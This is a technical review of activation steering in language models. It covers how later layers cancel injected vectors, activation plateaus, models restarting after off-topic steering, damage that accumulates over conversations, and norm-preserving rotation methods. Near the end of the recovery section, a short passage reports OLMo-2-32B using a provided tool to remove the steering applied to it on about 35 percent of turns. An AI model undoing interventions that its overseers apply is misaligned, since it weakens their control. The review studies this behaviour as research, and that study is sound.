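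They then averaged J with its transpose, which keeps the part of the response that matters for cancellation, and found the result's perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. A vector added along one of them leaves the layer with (1 + λ) times its original size in that direction, although the layer may also write in other directions. The layer cancels the addition in that direction when λ = −1, leaves it unchanged when λ = 0, and increases it by half when λ = 0.5.

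One analysis examined 50 pairs of opposing layers, using the fifty directions in which the earlier layer had written most. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5, so the later layer almost completely cancelled some of what it received and reinforced some of the rest. For 50 pairs of layers without the opposition, the eigenvalues formed a single cluster near 0.

Steering can therefore fail even when most of the added vector's length survives. For example, a vector with a component of 8 along a direction with λ = −1 and 6 along a direction with λ = 0.5 has a length of 10. After the next layer, the components are 0 and 9, so the vector has kept 90 percent of its length but turned by about 53 degrees. If the behaviour depended on the first component, the vector would no longer affect it.

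The eigenvalues are of limited use for predicting the effects of ordinary steering, for two reasons. First, the fifty directions held only a little over 15 percent of the squared length of the earlier layer's output. Second, the Jacobian describes the effect of small additions. Its error was around 5 percent for changes up to a tenth the length of that output, and most steering vectors are probably much longer.

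Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several possible meanings and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might produce the meanings "hundreds", "thousands" and "millions", and the next might keep only "millions". They did not test this idea directly.

Normalization is another possible cause of the opposition. Because it removes information about the length of the residual stream from a layer's input, the layer might write too much and the next layer might remove some of it. But that should produce a uniform reduction, while the eigenvalues show a selective one. The opposition was also strong in Gemma 2, which also normalizes each output before adding it to the stream, and in OLMo 2, which normalizes only the outputs. All these models still use normalization, so it could contribute, but it doesn't have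 to be in its usual position before each part for the opposition to occur.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the correction affects steering, but they did not test this with steering vectors. They note that some experimenters had to amplify a feature to as much as ten times its highest natural value, and propose that this was necessary to overwhelm the correction. A noisy vector or a poor choice of layer could also make such strengths necessary.

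A difference-of-means vector may escape much of this correction. The residual stream at a given layer contains what remains of earlier layers' outputs after correction, plus the latest layer's output, which the next layer has not yet corrected. Later layers should strongly cancel only the latest output. To test this, an experimenter could separate that output from the rest of the vector, steer with each part at equal length, and see which fades faster.

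### How an injected vector fades

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, followed injected vectors through Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models with opposing layers. They added vectors for concepts such as betrayal, recursion and origami, and compared the stream in the steered run with the stream in an unsteered run at every later layer. The cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1. The projection of their difference onto the injected direction shrank exponentially:

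projection = (steered stream − unsteered stream)·v / ‖v‖

Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively weakens perturbations. The rise in cosine similarity between the steered and unsteered runs is poor evidence for this, because similarity can rise even when nothing weakens the perturbation. Suppose the unsteered stream has length 10 and an experimenter adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, so the similarity between the two runs is 0.71. If later layers then add the same vector of length 50 to both runs, perpendicular to both streams, the similarity rises to 0.98. The injected vector keeps its full length, but the similarity rises because both streams now share a large component.

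The projection avoids this problem because subtracting one run from the other removes anything that later layers write equally in both. In the same example, the projection is 10 both before and after the later layers. It can shrink only if later layers write less along v in the steered run than in the unsteered run. Normalization cannot directly shrink the projection, because it does not divide the stream itself.

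A shrinking projection still has two possible causes. Later layers might write in the direction opposite to v, or they might normally write some content along v and omit it in the steered run. Hahami and colleagues also don't report how random vectors fade. In the Jacobian that Patrawala and colleagues examined, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, so a random vector might fade in much the same way.

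If each layer removes a fixed share of the added vector, an experimenter can make up for the loss by increasing α. At 10 percent per layer, 12 percent of the vector is left after 20 layers, and doubling α doubles what remains. Exponential fading could therefore weaken steering at every strength, but it would not create a range of strengths in which steering does nothing.

The effect of a vector can also grow while the vector fades. In another experiment, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at layer 2 into one of five sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. In every trial, all 32 attention heads in the next layer shifted their attention most towards the correct sentence. The researchers then applied the final normalization and the output matrix to the stream at earlier layers to see when the answer formed. The answer was correct 28 percent of the time at layer 4, 60 percent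 at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20, against 20 percent for guessing. Later layers had turned the injection into an answer that no longer depended on the original vector being present.

The model could identify the right sentence only after early injections. With ten sentences, its accuracy reached 88 percent for a vector of length 5 at layer 2, but was no better than chance at layers 11 to 20. Hahami and colleagues attribute this partly to the vector fading. But a vector added later passes through fewer layers, so it should fade less by the end. Their other explanation, that late injections leave the model too few layers to work out the answer, fits better. The late injections were probably also weaker relative to the residual stream, because the stream usually grows with depth and the experiment used the same range of vector lengths at every layer.

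### Activation plateaus

An activation plateau might explain a threshold, which exponential fading does not. A plateau is a range around a normal activation within which small changes barely affect later layers. Heimersheim and Mendel (*Interim research report*, 2024) found plateaus in GPT-2 Small by rotating early activations towards random directions. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no plateau when they started from artificial activations drawn at random.

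In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line from one real activation to another. They took two prompts that differed in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". They recorded the residual stream at that word after the first layer, replaced it with mixtures of the two vectors, and measured how much the last layer's output changed.

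When the two prompts had different meanings, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. When the prompts had similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations fall into stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

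Repeating this experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters showed that the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so the plateaus are learned.

The gap between the logits of the two prompts' most likely next tokens followed the same flat and steep pattern. Softmax competition cannot keep the logits themselves flat, so if a steered model's logits barely change at low steering strength, something before the output must be causing this.

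Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter with every layer between the altered activation and the measurement, so no single layer produced them. Holding all attention outputs at their average over the interpolation changed the curves little, but doing the same to the MLP outputs removed the plateaus.

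Mild responses in many layers can add up to a threshold. Let t be the position between two activations, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and suppose that each layer changes t to 3t² − 2t³. This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other value between 0 and 1 slightly towards the nearer end.

| Starting position | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
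| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.997 |

After three layers, going from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the effect by about 70. No layer in this example divides by a pooled signal or has its own threshold.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also tested a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, and its curves were almost identical to those of the ordinary model, so plateaus don't require normalization. Normalization might still contribute in ordinary models, because the residual stream became shorter near the boundary, and adding a vector of a given length changes the direction of a shorter stream more. The version without LayerNorm was also made from a model that had it, and its MLPs may have learned to do part of what LayerNorm did.

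Plateaus and opposition between adjacent layers seem to be separate phenomena. GPT-2 has plateaus but lacks the opposition, and Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in Phi, which also lacks the opposition. They name Gemma, which has the opposition, as an exception to their results on stable regions.

A plateau can also occur without cancellation. If later MLPs don't respond to a small added vector, it stays in the residual stream but becomes negligible by the last layer because the stream grows. The distance between the steered and unsteered outputs is small, just as it would be if a layer had removed the vector. An experimenter would need to measure the projection onto the added direction to tell the two cases apart.

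### Rotations that keep the norm fixed

A steering vector usually lengthens the stream, so a flat response could in principle come from a larger divisor. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoided this by rotating the activation h towards a direction d without changing its length:

h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

Here θ is the angle of rotation and d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to h. The two terms are perpendicular, and their squared lengths add up to ‖h‖² because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1.

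Because the norm is held fixed, its growth cannot explain the plateau. The angle also measures how much of an addition remains after normalization. A perpendicular steering vector of length ‖h‖ tan θ would give the next layer the same normalized input as a rotation by θ. A vector a tenth as long as the stream corresponds to about 6 degrees, one half as long to 27 degrees, and one equally long to 45 degrees. Since the angle already accounts for normalization, any flat range in a plot against it must come from how later layers respond. Adding the directions in the ordinary way gave similar results.

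One experiment on Gemma 2 9B used 33 concept directions, built as differences of means for ideas such as gender, wealth, refusal, French and Python. It rotated the residual stream at layer 2 and measured the resulting change near the end of the model. For each direction, it recorded the angle at which the change crossed a threshold, set at half the maximum change for the less responsive direction in each pair.

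Their main question was whether a model responds more to a single concept than to a mixture of two. They described the response to an addition with components x and y along two directions by the rule

|x/x₀|^p + |y/y₀|^p = 1

where x₀ and y₀ are the amounts at which each direction alone crosses the threshold. If p = 2, only the combined length matters once the experimenter has allowed for each direction's sensitivity. If p is above 2, an even mixture has to be longer than either direction alone. As p grows without limit, each direction gets an independent threshold.

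| Directions | Median p | Mean p | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts (differences of means) | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Found by sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Found by maximizing downstream change | 2.16 | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.02 | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation | 1.97 | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

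A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into a few directions from a large learned set. It is most useful to compare the concept directions with differences between unrelated texts, which come from the same subtraction but have no shared meaning. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

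Concept directions had exponents above 2 in all six models tested: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. Changing the layer, the measure of change, the threshold or the source of the text gave average exponents between 2.24 and 2.63.

The difference is consistent but small. To cross the threshold, an even mixture of two equally effective directions must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as either one alone. With p = 2.3, that is 4.6 percent longer. If either concept alone crosses the threshold at 30 degrees, the mixture crosses it at about 31.5 degrees.

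The true effect might be larger, because a measured concept direction probably approximates the one the model uses. In a small artificial network with known features, exponents were between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions. They fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. That network had only two layers and an unusual activation function, so the numbers are a rough guide at best.

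Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as error correction. Researchers commonly assume that models store more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. Directions for different concepts then overlap, so each active concept produces a little false activity along others. To compute with these concepts, a model must suppress the small errors while still responding to real signals. A vector made of small components along many concepts should therefore have less effect than an equally long vector along one concept.

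Plateaus have other possible explanations. Normal activations might lie on a curved surface, with later layers pulling small deviations back to it. Plateaus might also reflect a general robustness that has little to do with overlapping concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that in preliminary experiments, some directions with high exponents did not behave like concepts, so a high exponent alone does not show that a direction represents a concept.

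### What plateaus predict for steering

If plateaus cause weak steering, the effect on a single prompt should be much smaller than proportional at low strength and then rise steeply. This pattern should appear in the logits and late activations as well as in the text. Normalization should instead produce a nearly proportional effect at low strength, and softmax competition should produce a steady change in the difference between two logits, so plotting that difference against the steering strength α could distinguish the explanations.

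Some steering effects seem to have a threshold, such as the sudden improvement of Qwen2.5 in *FineSteer*. But in *They Infer What You Meant*, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the steering strength, with no sign of a threshold. That result is an average over many cases. If each prompt has a different threshold, the average can rise smoothly even though the effect on each prompt is abrupt. To check this, experimenters would need to measure how the effect changes with strength on individual prompts.

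Plateaus are flatter when more layers follow the change, so a vector added at an early layer should need to be larger relative to the residual stream than one added at a late layer. Janiak and colleagues found a smoother but still clear jump when they altered layer 7 of Qwen2 1.5B instead of layer 1. Most plateau experiments changed activations only at the last token of a short prompt, at an early layer. Steering usually changes a middle layer at every token position, which could lower its thresholds.

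An imprecise vector should be less effective at a given length. Suppose a steering vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true concept direction, and the rest of it is spread evenly over 100 unrelated directions to which the model is equally sensitive. It would cross the threshold at the same length as a perfect vector if p = 2, but would have to be about 13 percent longer if p = 2.3 and about 25 percent longer if p = 4. At the measured exponents, imprecision therefore raises the threshold too little to explain why some vectors need several times the usual strength.

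A more precise vector should also work at a lower strength. Bas and Novak's results seem to contradict this, since the best coefficient rose when they used more examples. But they recorded the coefficient at which the behaviour peaked, which depends on both the strength at which steering begins to work and the strength at which the text collapses. To test the prediction, an experimenter would have to scale vectors built from few and many examples to the same length, then compare the lowest strength at which each works.

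Plateaus might also help explain why strong steering damages text. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from directions found by a sparse autoencoder. Unlike real activations, these had no plateaus around them. A strongly steered activation is also artificial, and if it too lies outside any plateau, later layers would no longer absorb small irrelevant differences between tokens, which could then start to affect the text. Experimenters could check this by steering a model at several strengths and measuring how much a small random addition changes the output at each strength.

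## Recovery from steering during text generation

Normalization, attention and correction by later layers all act on a steering vector within one pass through the model, which produces one token. A reply takes hundreds of passes, and steering in one pass can affect later ones by two routes:

- **Text.** Steering changes which token the model picks, and every later pass reads that token as input.
- **The key-value cache.** To save computing, the model stores the keys and values of every token it has processed, and later tokens attend to the stored copies. After a steered token, some of those copies are altered.

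Within a single pass, the steering effect depends on the vector remaining present through many layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, while keeping what the layers in between had added. In all 14 cases, the intended effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, around layers 18 to 25.

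Steering can still affect the output in later forward passes, after the vector is no longer added. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering only at the start of a reply, sometimes at a single token, often preserved much of the effect of steering throughout the reply. The experiments could not distinguish between persistence through the generated text and persistence through altered internal states.

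### Restarts in the middle of a reply

A model can also use the text it has generated to detect that its response has gone wrong, as when it recovers from off-topic steering. McKenzie and colleagues call these recoveries endogenous steering resistance.

The researchers gave five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families 38 practical questions, such as how to organize a closet. At every generated token, they added a sparse autoencoder's direction for a feature unrelated to the question. They left out features that the question would activate anyway, and they left out abstract features because a model can more easily recognize a digression about something concrete. For each feature, they chose a strength at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the question and avoiding the steered topic.

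In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still included an irrelevant mention of Snell's law from optics.

A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each reply into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 replies. In about half of these, or 3.8 percent of all its replies, it recovered, meaning that its last attempt scored higher than its first. The other four models recovered in less than 1 percent of replies. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 replies.

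Vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6 percent, so recovery does not depend on sparse autoencoders. It is unclear why only one model recovered often. That model was the largest of the five, but the models also differed in architecture and training.

Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, slightly below the calibrated strength. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for a coherent correction. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each of the ten strengths had only about 226 replies. At the peak, about six replies (2.7 percent) restarted and about two (1.0 percent) recovered.

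Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic had a much larger effect, raising the restart rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 7.4 to 31.7 percent and the recovery rate from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. The share of restarts that succeeded stayed close to half, so the instruction made the model try more often without making it better at correcting itself. Training Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also increased restarts without raising their success rate.

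McKenzie and colleagues also searched for features involved in the restarts. They compared the model's activations on matching questions and answers with its activations on shuffled pairs, and found 26 features that differed. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent (from about 185 replies to 137). Setting random features with similar activity to zero did not reduce it.

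Eight of the 26 features were more active on matching pairs, so the features are not all simply detectors of off-topic text. The evidence from new questions is also limited. On 20 new questions, switching off all 26 features reduced recovery from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, or from about 12 replies to 9. This is a drop of about a quarter, although the paper's text gives a reduction of 30 to 45 percent.

### Two controls

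A restart might be a response to the steering vector or to the off-topic text it produced. To distinguish these possibilities, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies and had the same model continue them without steering. The model corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, so off-topic text alone can cause a restart.

Steered runs on the same questions restarted only 2 to 3 percent of the time. This gap probably exaggerates how much steering suppresses restarts, because the experiment used only questions whose steered replies had stayed off topic long enough to supply the opening text. That excluded questions on which the model had corrected itself early. The difference in success is harder to dismiss, since about 95 percent of corrections succeeded without steering and about 50 percent succeeded with it.

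Other evidence suggests that the text itself can prompt recovery. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), experimenters inserted an error into a chain of reasoning and had models continue it without steering. The models corrected the error in 27 percent of the continuations.

The second control concerns what happens after the restart. Once a model has written a few relevant sentences, those sentences could keep it on topic without any resistance to the vector. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues used 447 episodes of recovery and compared three kinds of steered text, which a judge scored for relevance:

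| Steered text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Written from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Written after an on-topic passage by the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| Written by the model after its own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage, which was as long as the text after the restart, accounts for a little under half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may keep the model on topic better than an ordinary passage does, or from an internal change after the restart.

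Selection probably explains part of it too. By the paper's definition, an episode counts as recovery only if the last attempt scored higher than the first. The third group therefore contains only text that had already turned out well, while the second includes both successes and failures. A fairer comparison would cut the recovered replies shortly after the restart, have the steered model continue them again, and score only the new text.

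### Whether recovery is gain control

The restart itself is not gain control, because it also happens when there is no vector whose effect a gain could reduce. It is less clear whether gain control plays a role after the restart. No one has measured a gain in these replies, so the change test and the restoration test remain unresolved.

On-topic text makes the steering vector less effective, much as a strong visual stimulus makes injected activity less effective in V1. Both gain control and simple addition predict this. Suppose the vector raises the logit of an off-topic word by 3. The word overtakes the best relevant word if it started 2 behind, but stays 3 behind if on-topic text had put it 6 behind, even though the vector adds 3 in both cases.

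An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by running the model over the same recovered reply with and without the vector, then measuring how much the vector changes the logits before and after the restart. If it changes them less after the restart, something inside the model has weakened its effect. Repeating the steered run with the normalization divisors from the unsteered run would then show whether normalization was responsible.

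The 26 features might contribute to such a change. After a restart, they were still about twice as active as in replies that stayed on topic from the beginning. They could be helping the model stay on topic or just responding to what remains of the steered topic.

Restarts are too rare to explain most steering failures. They also require visibly wrong text, which weak steering does not produce. A vector for joy or refusal usually leaves the reply on topic, so the model would be less likely to restart.

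The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it may have missed other kinds of recovery. A model that drifted back to the question without comment would have scored zero. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual improvement, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of only 3.3 to replies that this judge had rated 8 or more out of 10. Some of those replies had never left the topic, and others were in a foreign language. The smaller models might therefore recover without comment more often than the figures suggest.

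Models can also respond to steering through their actions. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports an experiment in which OLMo-2-32B had a tool that removed the steering. The model used it on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering, 4 to 5 percent under positive steering and 7 percent under random vectors. In one of those turns, it also wrote that it had no personal experiences. A judge that looks for restarts would miss this tool use, which removes the vector and does not involve a gain.

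### Accumulation over a conversation

Steering can do more damage over longer stretches of text instead of wearing off. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that its effects spread to higher layers and later tokens, where small changes compound. They cite this as a reason to edit the KV cache once, after the prompt, but they do not measure the compounding.

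*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports measurements from 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The experimenters kept the cache between turns and steered towards five concepts, including islands and mathematics, in 30 conversations per method. The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge rated at least 1 out of 2, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

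| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |
| Difference of means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Filtered vector | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |

With the difference-of-means vector, replies fell into repetitive loops while the concept stayed about as common as before. If the model had been recovering by reducing its response to the vector, the concept should have become less common and the text more fluent. The concept became somewhat less common only with the written instruction.

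The filtered vector did much less damage. It leaves out directions in which other concepts, such as topic or style, vary more, so unintended content in the vector may be a large part of what accumulates. Each method used a separately chosen strength, though, so differences in strength could also contribute.

Steering fewer tokens also seems to help. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a steered copy of Llama-3.3-70B talked with an unsteered copy that played the user. Over ten turns of steering towards compassion, coherence declined when every token received the same vector but held up under two methods that changed only tokens on the wrong side of a threshold. Over five turns of steering towards honesty, coherence held up under all three methods, but uniform steering again produced the most repetition. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse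 Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that text is less repetitive when steering weakens over the course of a reply than when it stays constant.

These results don't show whether the damage comes from the cache or from the text. A model that reads its own repetitive replies may repeat itself even if every stored key and value is normal. If steering adds a vector u to the values of steered tokens, the output of a head that gives those tokens a share s of its attention shifts by su. Since s can't exceed 1, the cache can in principle add at most u to the head's output. With an unsteered prompt of 100 tokens and evenly spread attention, s reaches 0.5 after 100 steered tokens and 0.9 after 900.

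Steering's influence through the cache moves up at least one layer each time it passes from one token to another, so it eventually runs out of layers. Its influence through the generated text has no such limit, because every new token enters at the first layer. So if fluency keeps falling over many turns, the text is probably involved.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) separated the effects carried by the generated text from those carried by the cache, using a vector that makes Qwen3-1.7B check its mathematical reasoning less often. The vector had the same norm as the activation, but Vitenko added it only at paragraph breaks. Vitenko then ran the model twice over 789 steered answers, once with the vector and once without it. Because the text was identical, any difference at an unsteered position had to come through the cache.

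After a steered break, the vector typically made the next token 793 times as likely. At all other positions, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1 percent of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2, so almost none of the effect persisted through the cache. But only about 1 percent of tokens followed a steered break, so later tokens had few altered keys and values to attend to. The effect might still accumulate when an experimenter steers every token.

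The same method would work for long conversations. An experimenter could keep the text of the first 19 turns, rebuild the cache without steering, and then steer the twentieth reply as before. If that reply became fluent, the cache would be the cause. If it still fell into loops, the text would be enough to cause them.

Vitenko also checked whether the vector loses its effect with repeated use, as it would if the model gradually lowered its gain. In an earlier test with a similar vector, 46.8 percent of paragraphs 31 to 50 began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait", without steering. With a random vector, 43.1 percent did. With the steering vector, none did, and neither did any of the first five paragraphs. The effect did not fade, but the test could have missed a moderate fall in gain, because the vector was strong enough to remove nearly all the expressions of doubt being counted.

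## Steering methods that control the norm

If the growing norm of the residual stream is what spoils steering, methods that hold the norm fixed should work better than plain addition. Several groups have built such methods, which turn the stream towards the steering vector without lengthening it. To compare them, it helps to write the stream at one token as a length and a direction:

h = r (k v̂ + √(1 − k²) u)

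Here r is the norm of the stream, v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length one, and u is the vector of length one along the part of the stream perpendicular to v̂. The alignment k is the cosine of the angle θ between the stream and v̂.

### Six ways to move the stream

| Method | Steered stream | Norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | h + αv̂ | Varies |
| Addition, then rescaling | r (h + αv̂) / ‖h + αv̂‖ | r |
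| Rotation by an angle φ | r (cos(θ − φ) v̂ + sin(θ − φ) u) | r |
| Rotation to a set alignment γ | r (γ v̂ + √(1 − γ²) u) | r |
| Matched addition | h + αv̂, with a separate α for each token | Varies |
| Rotation with a norm scale β | βr (γ v̂ + √(1 − γ²) u) | βr |

Matched addition picks α so that each token reaches the target alignment γ:

α = r (γ √(1 − k²) / √(1 − γ²) − k)

All six methods keep the residual stream vector in the plane of v̂ and u, so they differ only in how far they turn each token's vector and what length they give it. Plain addition with α = 100 turns a vector perpendicular to v̂ by 51 degrees if its length is 80 and by 40 degrees if its length is 120. Rotation by a given angle turns both vectors equally.

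Matched addition and rotation to a set alignment produce vectors that point in the same direction at every token and differ only in length. The next table shows this for a token that starts perpendicular to v̂, with lengths given as multiples of its original norm.

| Target alignment γ | Angle turned | Length of the addition | Norm after matched addition | Other content after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
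| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

Rotation keeps the residual stream's norm fixed by shrinking its other content as the steering component grows, while matched addition leaves that content at full length and lets the norm increase.

The COAST method also sets the alignment and keeps the norm, but it lets the other content turn too. According to *One Token Can Be Enough*, COAST picks the vector with the target alignment that least disturbs the original, counting changes more heavily in directions where activations are usually large. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) notes that using one target for all tokens turns those unrelated to the concept furthest, so it makes the target proportional to each token's existing alignment.

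### The argument for rotation

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) give two main reasons to rotate activations. First, the right α depends on the norm, which differs between layers and models. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, for example, a Llama model needed an α of only 5 to 25, much less than a Qwen model whose activations generally had larger norms. An angle means the same thing in both models. Second, RMSNorm discards the norm of the residual stream before each attention and MLP block, which suggests that direction carries the information.

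The argument about units is sound, although stating α as a fraction of the norm solves the same problem. The argument from RMSNorm is a good reason to describe steering by its angle, but it gives no reason to preserve the norm, because keeping the norm fixed cannot protect the next part of the model if that part never receives it.

Vu and Nguyen rotate within a fixed plane instead of the plane of v̂ and u:

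h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ (cos ψ b₁ + sin ψ b₂)

Here h_P is the part of the activation in the rotation plane, ψ is the target angle, and b₁ is the steering direction. The perpendicular direction b₂ comes from how steering directions vary between layers. The rotation changes only h_P, so if h_P is a tenth as long as the activation, the activation's cosine similarity with b₁ cannot exceed 0.1. In the experiments, the rotation was applied just after the normalization layers, so it changed the inputs to attention and the MLPs but did not directly change the residual stream.

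Keeping the norm fixed did not guarantee readable text in these experiments, which mostly concerned refusals. Models with 3 billion parameters often became incoherent unless Vu and Nguyen rotated only the activations that already pointed towards b₁. The formula replaces h_P with another vector of equal length in the same plane, so by Pythagoras the activation's norm stays the same. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, blame such incoherence on the formula changing the norm, but their proof shows only that the vector changes.

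### Direction and norm as carriers of concepts

The most thorough test of these ideas is *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, by Aparin and Gaintseva. They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each model and dataset, they built a difference-of-means vector from 256 pairs of texts and steered every token position at a layer 75 percent of the way through the model. They measured task success, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, and accuracy on 300 general knowledge and reasoning questions from the MMLU benchmark.

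*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* treats activations as points on a sphere, on the grounds that norms at a given layer are nearly the same for all inputs. At the last token of the prompt, the standard deviation of the norm was 6 to 9 percent of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma differs because it also normalizes the output of each attention and MLP block. When norms vary, a method can still restore each token's original norm, but the activations don't all lie on one sphere.

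Next they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from an activation. Each probe received the full activation, the activation rescaled to length one, or the norm alone. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one of the sentiment datasets, accuracy was 92.5 percent with the full activation, 92.4 percent with the rescaled activation and 53.4 percent with the norm alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and the norm alone gave between 45 and 58 percent, close to guessing.

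The small effect of rescaling is weak evidence, because rescaling removes only one number from a vector with thousands. The poor accuracy of the norm alone is stronger evidence, especially in Gemma, where the norm varies a lot and could have carried information. But a norm that carries no information about a concept can still affect steering towards that concept.

### Three comparisons of the norm

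Rescaling the stream after plain addition had little effect on task scores and perplexity, so the growth of the norm does not seem to cause plain addition's problems. This is not a restoration test of gain control, because rescaling also shrinks the added vector.

The result was different when addition and rotation were matched to reach the same alignment. Rotation preserves the norm, while addition lets it grow. The two methods performed similarly at low alignments, but at high ones rotation usually raised perplexity much more and reduced MMLU accuracy more.

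Aparin and Gaintseva then varied β while holding the alignment fixed. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its unsteered value, averaged over models and datasets, and the gain in task score in percentage points.

| γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1.0 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
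| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and changed the task gain by only 1.4 points. β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in each of the 70 runs at this alignment. Strong steering degraded the 70-billion-parameter model more, but that model showed the same pattern, with perplexity falling from 453 to 282 times its normal value.

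The 1.8-fold reduction in perplexity has little practical value. Even the lower perplexity is 83.5 times normal, which means the model can no longer predict ordinary text and steering has failed at both settings. At γ = 0.3, where the damage was moderate, β made almost no difference. Perplexity also exaggerates the change because it is the exponential of cross-entropy. If we treat the averages as if they came from one run, the increase in cross-entropy over the unsteered model falls from about 5.0 to 4.4, or 12 percent.

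The best β could also be higher than any tested, because the highest β tested gave the lowest perplexity at γ = 0.5 and 0.7. Matched addition at γ = 0.7 lengthens a perpendicular token by a factor of 1.4.

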